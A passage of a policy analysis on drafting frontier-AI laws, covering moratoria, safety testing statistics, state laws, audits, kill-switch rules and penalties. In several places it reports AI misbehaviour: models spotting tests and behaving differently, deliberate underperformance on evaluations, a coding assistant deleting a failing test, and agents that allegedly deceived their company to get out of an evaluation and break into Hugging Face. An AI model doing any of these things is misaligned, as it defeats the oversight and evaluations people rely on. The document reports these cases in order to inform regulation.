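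| Foreign event | 1992 nuclear testing law | A country that poses no new threat triggers it | No foreign country triggers it |

Scientific consensus is the only condition in the table that depends directly on whether AI has become safe, but it is also the hardest to apply. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had built a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. But during the halt, researchers could test those methods only on existing models, and success there might not carry over to a far more capable system. Drafters would also have to specify whose agreement counts, for instance that of 20 members of a 30-member panel chosen by national academies of science.

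The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill has no provision for ending it. If scientists learned to control superintelligence, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could build it. Some supporters seem to want something less permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told AP that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reports.

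### The 1992 nuclear testing law

On September 23, 1992, the United States conducted its last nuclear test before the moratorium. Days later, President George H.W. Bush signed a spending bill containing the moratorium, although he objected to that clause. The clause moved through three stages.

Until July 1993, the law prohibited every nuclear test. After that, the government could conduct up to 15 tests over about three years, mainly to make weapons safer. The President first had to report to Congress on the planned tests and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution against them. After September 30, 1996, the law prohibited all tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

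President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the halt in July 1993 and kept it in place after China tested a weapon that October. The weapons laboratories developed computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments to check whether old warheads still worked. In May 1998 India and Pakistan tested weapons, which ended the statutory prohibition, but Clinton didn't resume testing. By then he had signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Senate later rejected, and the laboratories could do much of their work without nuclear explosions.

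The limit of 15 tests is worth copying because a number is harder for a company to interpret loosely than the words "safety research". An AI moratorium could allow, say, five supervised training runs a year to test ways of controlling models, with each run no larger than the largest completed before the law took effect.

The foreign trigger is a worse model. India's tests gave the United States no particular reason to test its own weapons, but they ended the prohibition anyway. An AI version would also be harder to verify, because seismometers can detect a nuclear test but not a training run in a foreign data center. American companies that wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to believe rumors of such a run. A drafter who needs a foreign trigger should require the President to certify the run to Congress with evidence, and should limit the trigger to runs that exceed the best American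 models.

### Objections from critics

The most common objection is that foreign developers would carry on. MIRI largely agrees. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Earlier that month he had urged Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Even the findings in S. 4214 quote Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as supporting a slowdown only if other countries join in.

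Casar replies that no other industry gets to regulate itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This supports regulation but doesn't answer the point about China. A better answer is in his bill, which would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. With a six-month lead, the United States could pause for about six months of negotiations without losing much of its position. The objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended American pause than against a short one that Congress must vote to extend if talks are making progress.

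Critics also say that a pause would lead to deaths by delaying medical research. Casar himself is excited about "medical breakthroughs" from AI. His bill would probably not restrict most specialized medical models, because few come near 10^25 operations. But ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10^24, so under MIRI's lower limit it would have needed one of the exceptions for specialized systems.

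Some of the loss would remain, because general models help scientists too. If a two-year pause delayed treatments that would save 100,000 people a year, 200,000 more people would die. If the same pause reduced the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 40,000, it would on average save as many people alive today. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger will readily accept that trade, but someone who thinks the pause would merely move the danger to another country will see no benefit to offset the deaths.

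Opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill on the right distrust the regulator as well as the pause. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that a Cabinet agency that decides which systems may proceed could become politicized. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, which would give an unfriendly official many possible targets. A bipartisan commission with staggered terms would be harder for one president to capture than a department whose secretary he can dismiss, but the commission might also take longer to write the rules that end the pause.

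One technical objection is that companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms on small models during a pause on training, then use everything at once when it ended. Suppose that each year a company's stock of chips doubled and its algorithms became three times as efficient. After two years it would have four times as many chips and algorithms nine times as efficient, so its first training run after the pause could be equivalent to one 36 times as large as its last run before the pause. Without a pause, developers would have made the same gain in smaller steps and might have noticed problems along the way.

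Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't sell new models, so the jump could be smaller. The two Sanders bills also partly cover each other's gaps. S. 4214 would stop new data centers but not training, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause training but, as its sponsors describe it, not construction. Neither bill is aimed at research that uses small models to develop better algorithms.

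A drafter could limit the jump by capping the size of training runs after the pause and raising the cap in stages. To start from the old level of ability, the first cap would have to be lower than the largest run completed before the pause, because algorithms would have improved since then. In the example, better algorithms would make a run equivalent to one nine times as large, so the first cap would have to be one-ninth of the old record.

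## Writing performance standards, safety plans and audits

A cap on training runs limits how much compute a company may use, while a performance standard limits the result and lets the company decide how much compute to use. US aviation law, for example, requires the maker of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full load of passengers and crew can get from the cabin to the ground within 90 seconds. The maker may meet this standard with more doors, faster slides or fewer seats.

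The rule also specifies the test, and anyone with a stopwatch could check the result. The test takes place in the dark, with no more than half of the emergency exits open. At least 35% of the passengers must be over 50, and three life-size dolls stand in for babies. When Airbus ran the test on its A380 in 2006, 873 people got out in 78 seconds, and one of them broke a leg.

The standard for aircraft systems is harder to check. Regulators expect a failure that would bring down the plane to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 33 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate of a system from the failure records of its parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

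US guidance does not apply this calculation to software, because nobody can count the errors left in a finished program. Manufacturers instead follow a strict development process, with more checks for more dangerous functions. The numbers also depend on assumptions about people. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a flight-control program on the 737 MAX wrongly pushed the nose down. That assumption failed in two crashes, which killed 346 people.

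AI models are software too, so aviation is a better precedent for regulating how companies develop them than for capping their failure rate.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a legislature set a failure rate anyway: "A developer may not release a model that gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent more than once in 10,000 attempts."

A tester makes *n* independent attempts and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

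(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if the model fails once.

Software can easily run 30,000 tests, but the formula works only if the tests are independent. If a tester writes 300 different tricks and rewords each one 100 times, the rewordings of each trick will probably succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to that from 300 tests than from 30,000.

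The tests also have to resemble actual use. Some people who use AI models search for ways around the safeguards and share what works, whereas airline passengers don't try to make the evacuation slides fail. A trick the tester didn't test could raise the failure rate from almost zero to almost 100% for everyone who copies it.

A model that behaves differently when tested causes a worse problem. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean tests provide evidence about its behavior in use, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, the clean results provide no such evidence. Nobody knows the real share for current models, though Apollo Research has found some of them deliberately doing badly on a test.

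For loss of control, it isn't clear what counts as one attempt. Bommasani and colleagues cite the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation as a reason to draw on many kinds of evidence. If a legislature wrote a failure rate into law today, companies could probably pass the test without showing that their models were safe.

### What legislatures wrote instead

Most frontier AI laws are management-based rules, which require a company to write, follow and disclose its own risk plan but do not specify the result the plan must achieve.

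SB 53 is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's law is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For Illinois's SB 315, the table relies on CSIS and on Future of Privacy Forum, which wrote before the governor signed the bill. The EU deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act.

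| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus audits | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | More than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | No minimum; one death is enough for a "serious incident" |
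| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ); 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside auditors | Optional | Optional | Required | Optional under the Act; the code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

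The Future of Privacy Forum lists the Illinois reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS lists it as 15 days. A developer could meet either deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

The state laws mostly hold a large developer to its own plan. SB 53 requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, security and internal use. A company that promises outside testing for 12 dangers and completes only 11 of the tests has broken the law, while one that promises to "consider external testing where appropriate" and does none after considering it probably hasn't. A careful company's lawyers will therefore advise it to promise less.

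California's plans must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York tried to get more detail by requiring plans to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Neither law sets a minimum for what the plan must achieve. A company can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is narrow in California and New York. A company that discovers that a spy has stolen its model has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control. This looks like a serious mistake, because the point of a warning system is to learn of such events before anyone dies.

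OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under California's definition. No public account mentions an injury, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The incident would therefore qualify only if OpenAI's agents had used deception against the company to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute each of those points. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a federal discussion draft released in June would have removed the requirement of actual harm, but the draft also left out deception.

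Another gap in New York's penalty clause is that it lets the attorney general seek fines only from a "large frontier developer", although every frontier developer must report incidents. A smaller laboratory that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership and contact details before they operate in the state, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

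For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the European maximum would be $600 million. A California prosecutor could allege several violations, but the fines would probably matter less to the company than the bad publicity.

### Evidence from the first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Little public evidence about compliance exists so far, partly because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. California's first anonymized summary of incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's in January 2028.

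A company's own safety plan can be hard to enforce. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model in case it acted against its operators' wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. To settle the question, a court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can change.

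The accusation came from outsiders. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If enforcement depends on tips, it matters which insiders the law protects. SB 53 lets employees report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and forbids retaliation. But late amendments removed contractors from that protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York dropped all whistleblower protections from its bill.

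Older evidence concerns voluntary promises. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. A tracker of companies' commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Those grades support making the promises binding, but they don't show that the promises would make good law.

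### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closer to a performance standard, because it lists the abilities a company must have and lets it decide how to engineer them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the Congress ended.

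The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, 90 days to write a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

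The Secretary could order a company to use these abilities after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster would not be enough by itself.

The definition of an incident partly makes up for this. It includes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended conduct, far below the states' thresholds. It also includes events that harm nobody, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished. Companies would have to report every such incident within 15 days, so the department might receive thousands of trivial reports.

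Testing is the weakest part. The bill requires the department to verify a shutdown through an audit, telemetry or an inspection, but only after the company confirms that it has carried out an order. The bill doesn't require a drill beforehand or set a time limit for shutting down. It also excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could therefore argue that it had broken no rule, provided it repaired the switch within that period.

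A drafter could turn this into a real performance standard:

"A covered company shall stop every copy of a system that it operates within ten minutes of an order, and shall demonstrate this ability twice a year on a date that the Secretary chooses without notice."

A full shutdown drill would disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on the model. The Secretary could test one data center at a time, but that wouldn't show whether the company knew where all its copies were running. Stopping a cooperative model also wouldn't prove that the company could stop one that resisted.

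The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the agents had left the "controlled environment" in which, by the bill's definition, red-teaming takes place. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define. Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill would apply, since the model was unreleased and the bill is about systems that companies offer to others. But that condition is in the bill's definition of the company, so a company that already sells one large model might also be covered for its unreleased ones. Congress could settle the testing question by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects a computer outside the test.

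Copied models are a harder problem because a developer can't control a stolen or published copy. Thousands of people may run a published model, and almost none of them will earn $500 million from it. A developer that only published weights might also fall outside the bill, which covers companies that provide access through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." The Secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu arguing that closed-weight models are already carrying out unauthorized hacks, which is a fair reason to start with those models.

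The sponsor's copy of the AI Kill Switch Act is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That timing doesn't fit the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has a better objection in the same article. He doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and fears that companies would meet the federal minimum and stop competing on safety. A shutdown order would come too late for an attack that takes minutes, but it could help with one that lasts for days, as the Hugging Face attack did.

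### Drafting an audit clause

If a legislature can't specify the safety outcome a developer must achieve, it can still require someone other than the developer to check the safety plan. The drafter then has to decide what the auditor certifies. The narrowest option is to certify that the company followed its own plan. A committee version of SB 53 would have required an annual audit of this kind starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the start was delayed because the auditing industry was so new. The legislature later dropped the requirement.

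A broader certificate would also cover whether the plan is adequate. The June discussion draft in Congress would have required licensed auditors to assess both every six months, with access to unredacted documents.

An auditor can check from logs and interviews whether a company ran the tests it promised, but needs a standard to judge whether those tests were enough. Accountants can compare a company's books with published accounting rules, while AI auditors have no comparable standard. Two AI companies could therefore receive the same certificate for very different levels of safety, and the public would probably read both certificates as meaning "safe". A statute should at least require the auditor to state whether the certificate means that the company ran the tests it promised or that those tests were enough.

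How auditors are paid affects what they report. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

Good experimental evidence supports going further. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

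An AI law could copy this by collecting a fee from each large developer and letting the agency assign the auditor. New York already charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office and could collect this fee the same way. Having a second team recheck audits would be harder, because few people can audit a frontier model and the second team would need the same access as the first. The experiment also changed several things at once, so a legislature that copied only the payment rule might get a smaller effect.

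**Liability** has to be high enough to deter careless audits, but not so high that nobody will do them. Judge Cardozo faced this problem in 1931, when a lender sued accountants who had approved the books of an insolvent rubber importer. He allowed a claim for fraud but not for carelessness, because making the accountants liable for carelessness to everyone who might rely on their certificate could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class."

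The problem is worse for AI, since no auditing firm could pay for a catastrophe. A statute could make auditors liable for knowingly or recklessly making false statements, cap the damages for carelessness, and let the agency bar a firm from further audits. It should also state that passing an audit does not protect the developer from a lawsuit, because otherwise the companies with the most to hide would benefit most from a certificate.

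A drafter has to decide what happens when there is no accepted method for assessing a risk, as with loss of control. An accountant who can't get enough evidence issues a "disclaimer of opinion", which states no conclusion. If an AI law treats a disclaimer as a pass, the audit doesn't restrict the least understood dangers. If the law requires a clean opinion before release, a disclaimer blocks the model, and the audit clause becomes a moratorium that the legislature didn't explicitly vote for.

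The EU code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. This keeps the market open, but a shortage of experts is most likely for new dangers. It would be more honest to make the gap visible:

"For each danger in the developer's plan, the auditor shall state which test it used, whether independent experts accept that test, and the highest failure rate that the results cannot rule out."

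An auditor who ran 300 independent tests without a failure would have to report that the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and one who had no valid test would have to say so. The legislature would still have to decide whether the model could be sold, but auditors would no longer make that decision for it through vague wording.

### A first step, or a license to take the risk

Supporters of management-based laws can fairly argue that nobody knows enough to write stricter ones. Companies understand their own models better than any agency does, and they can revise a plan within weeks when a new danger appears. Requiring a company to follow its published plan lets a state enforce the company's promises. Incident reports and audits might eventually give an agency the evidence to set stricter standards. New York's office can already add reporting requirements by regulation. The state's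 law also preserves other legal remedies, so an injured person could use a company's failure to follow its plan as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit.

The objection is that a developer can still legally release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its new model will help someone kill more than 50 people. It publishes a summary of that assessment, applies the modest safeguards in its plan and releases the model, because the plan allows that level of risk. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't forbid this. The EU's duty to reduce risks gives regulators more grounds to intervene, though it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. Both state laws include a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but neither law requires it.

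Both sides could be right, since a law may be a useful first step and still permit a catastrophe. In practice, a first law should be judged by whether it makes a stricter one easier to pass. CSIS treats the measures most jurisdictions now share as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. If Congress enacted that minimum and blocked stricter state laws, the minimum would be hard to raise.

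A legislature can combine a plan with a required result, but the statute has to authorize both. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to write and follow their own safety plans. It also limited the share of samples that could test positive for salmonella, to 7.5% for ground beef. Supreme Beef, a Texas processor, failed the salmonella tests three times, and it sued when the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2001 because the meat inspection statute let the department regulate conditions inside a plant but not salmonella that arrived in the raw meat. An AI law that starts with safety plans should give the agency express power to set a required result later and to stop a model that fails to meet it.

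## Powers, penalties and challenges in court

A frontier AI regulator would face companies with far more money for lawyers than Supreme Beef had, so its statute has to grant every power the regulator will need, in wording that will survive a legal challenge.

### The powers an agency needs

An agency can't enforce a compute threshold without seeing compute records. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would require developers to disclose internal materials such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the European Union has already used Article 91 of the AI Act to request information from more than 30 AI companies. The power to demand information should also cover cloud providers and chip sellers, because an agency can't check a developer's claims if the developer is its only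 source.

**Secrets** need protection once the agency has them. A government server full of model weights would be a target for foreign spy services, and in 2015 the government admitted that hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people from its personnel office. A safer clause would let officials test the weights on the developer's premises and take away only the results. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to leak a company's trade secrets. If the agency promises to keep them confidential and then publishes them, the government may also have to pay compensation, as the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data.

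**Inspection** lets the agency check whether a site matches its paperwork. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each commercial reactor site. Inspectors at the largest data centers would need the right to see chip-use logs, run their own tests, and interview engineers without a manager present.

An agency also needs the power to reject a useless document. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of such documents.

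Under the same draft, the government could penalize a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records, but Bullock found no clear duty to fix the problems an auditor identified. A developer could hire an auditor on time, hand over all its records, learn that its safeguards didn't work and keep operating the model without fixing them. One sentence would close this gap: "Within 30 days after an auditor reports a serious deficiency, the developer shall correct it or stop operating the model."

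**Emergency orders** should come in several strengths, because an agency that can only destroy a model or leave it alone will hesitate for too long. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or render it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Disconnection is often the best first order because it preserves the evidence and the company can reverse it if the alarm was false.

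**Staff** are hard to hire on government pay. The general federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and a leading laboratory may pay a good researcher several times that. Congress lets financial regulators set higher salaries, and an AI agency would need the same permission and the power to hire within weeks. It would also need a rule against its staff owning shares in AI companies. A long ban on working for those companies after leaving the agency would prevent some corruption, but it would deter recruits who have few other places to work.

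Congress usually provides **money** in two steps, first authorizing it and then appropriating it. The June draft would have taken only the first step, authorizing $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal evaluator. Congress can instead write a permanent source of funds into the statute, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024.

**Whistleblowers** matter because they can report dangers that no law forbids. The June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. If an engineer told the government that a model had learned to hide its activity from the monitoring software, and no law forbade training such a model, the draft would not have stopped her employer from firing her. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill, would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific"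 danger to public safety, and Bullock recommends copying it.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can make an extra $500 million in profit by releasing a model three months before it finishes the tests that the law requires. If the company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > $500 million.

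| Penalty | Size of the fine | Chance of paying it that would deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap, as in California | $1 million | None; the company gains even if it always pays |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | None |
| 3% of worldwide revenue, as in the EU | $600 million | 83% |
| Twice the gain, which federal law generally allows for crimes | $1 billion | 50% |
| 10% of worldwide revenue | $2 billion | 25% |

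The daily fine comes from S. 2938, under which violators would pay at least $1 million per day, according to CongressDocket, a bill-tracking site. A court could impose a higher fine, but a company planning its budget can't assume that one will.

The inspection and whistleblower clauses affect this calculation as much as the fine does. If the chance of paying is 10%, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. If inspectors raise the chance to 40%, it has to exceed only $1.25 billion. A large fine can also raise the chance of detection. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At that rate, a whistleblower would get at least $60 million from a $600 million fine, which might persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career. She would get nothing from a $1 million fine, because it doesn't exceed the threshold.

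A fine set as a share of revenue does not deter a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, and the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million would be a minor expense for it. A drafter could base the fine on spending instead, for example 10% of what the laboratory spent on AI development in the past year.

Prison affects an executive's decisions differently from a fine because her company can pay the fine but can't serve her sentence. Suppose the government detects 30% of violations, prosecutes half of those and wins half of the prosecutions. The chance of conviction is then only 7.5%, but with an average sentence of five years, the executive faces an expected four and a half months in prison. Many people would find that frightening enough. Catching more offenders would probably deter more violations than raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20, since criminologists have generally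 found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

These measures do little against a founder who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will control the future, or that a rival will otherwise build something worse. To stop such a founder, the statute must authorize an order that physically halts the work.

### The penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

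In their one-page summary, the sponsors promised up to 20 years in prison for people who attempted to "violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that did so. According to Tom's Guide, the introduced bill sets prison terms for "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. A hobbyist working alone could therefore face prison, but an ordinary engineer at an authorized company apparently would not.

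Reason reports that the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the precursor traits it lists. "Possess" could cover a student who has downloaded a model, and "fund" could cover a pension fund with shares in an AI company. If the bill has no grace period, someone who lawfully downloaded a model before enactment could be breaking the law by keeping it.

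The bill requires recklessness, which usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that an executive meant to build a forbidden system, only that she knew she might be doing so. One trait the bill lists for such systems is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. An executive who had read that estimate could hardly claim she had never considered that her system might have this capacity.

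But if people can go to prison because they knew of a risk, some companies will avoid finding out. A laboratory can plead ignorance if it never tests its model for a forbidden trait, while testing may reveal that it possesses a forbidden system. A drafter could counter this incentive with a clause such as "A person who reports a listed trait within 72 hours of discovering it, and secures the system as the Department directs, does not commit an offense by possessing it."

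**The corporate death penalty** is a slogan that needs a legal meaning. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, written before the sponsors introduced the bill, explains it as forcing a company to dissolve and lose its charter. American companies usually get their charters from a state, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from Delaware, so a federal order to cancel one would be unusual. Tom's Guide says the introduced bill would take away a company's authorization to operate. That is easier to administer, because the government would only be withdrawing something it had granted. Banking law has a precedent, since regulators can terminate the federal charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering.

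Shutting down a company is also hard to reverse. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States. When an AI company dissolves, its creditors sell whatever is valuable, and its most valuable asset may be the forbidden model. The statute should put the model's weights in government custody before anyone closes the company.

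**Forfeiture** would let the government take intellectual property and assets associated with a violation. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court held that taking all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveler had failed to report carrying out of the country was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offense. A drafter who wants forfeiture to survive in court should limit it to serious violations, because a court would probably reject the seizure of a $5 billion data center whose owner filed a form late.

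### Is 20 years the penalty for building a nuclear weapon?

The prison term is lighter than the penalties in the Atomic Energy Act, although the sponsors describe it as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons".

| Law | Offense | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 92 | Taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
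| Atomic Energy Act, section 57 | Unlicensed dealings in plutonium or enriched uranium | Willful | Up to 10 years; up to life if the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Federal criminal code, section 832 | Helping the nuclear weapons program of a foreign terrorist power | Willful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| Export Control Reform Act | Breaking export controls | Willful | Up to 20 years |
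| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Breaking the ban | Reckless | Up to 20 years |

A 20-year sentence matches the penalty for helping a terrorist power's nuclear program, so the comparison has some basis. But someone who knowingly helps build an atomic bomb faces at least 25 years, which is more than the AI bill's maximum.

A more important difference is the state of mind each law requires. Every nuclear offense in the table requires knowledge or willfulness, while the AI bill would imprison people for a less culpable state of mind. This matters because a company could create a forbidden AI system by accident, unlike an atomic bomb. The sponsors could argue that carelessness with AI might cause a worse disaster than a bomb would. A more cautious drafter would keep the long prison sentences for people who knew what they were doing and punish recklessness with fines and a ban on working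 in the industry.

### How much Congress can leave to the agency

Under the **nondelegation doctrine**, Congress can't hand over its power to make law, but it can let an agency fill in the details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle". In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a broad grant of power in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about the charges that pay for telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. The Court looked for a general policy that the agency must pursue and boundaries on its authority. A clause letting a secretary forbid "any AI system that the Secretary considers dangerous" implies a policy but sets no boundaries. The statute would set boundaries if it named the dangers and fixed a range for the compute threshold.

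Delegation is more sensitive when breaking the agency's rule is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), two defendants were convicted of making a drug that the Attorney General had temporarily banned under a power to deal with an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because Congress had listed what the Attorney General must consider and limited how long the ban could last. It did not decide whether Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when breaking the agency's rule is a crime. A statute that lets an AI agency lower a compute threshold backed by criminal penalties should include a similar list of factors and time limit.

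The **major questions doctrine** applies when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required "clear congressional authorization" and found none in the old, vaguely worded clause that the agency had used to move power companies away from coal. Halting frontier AI would surely count as a major question. Because courts may be this skeptical, Bullock warns against relying on CAISI's general rulemaking power to make companies fix what auditors find.

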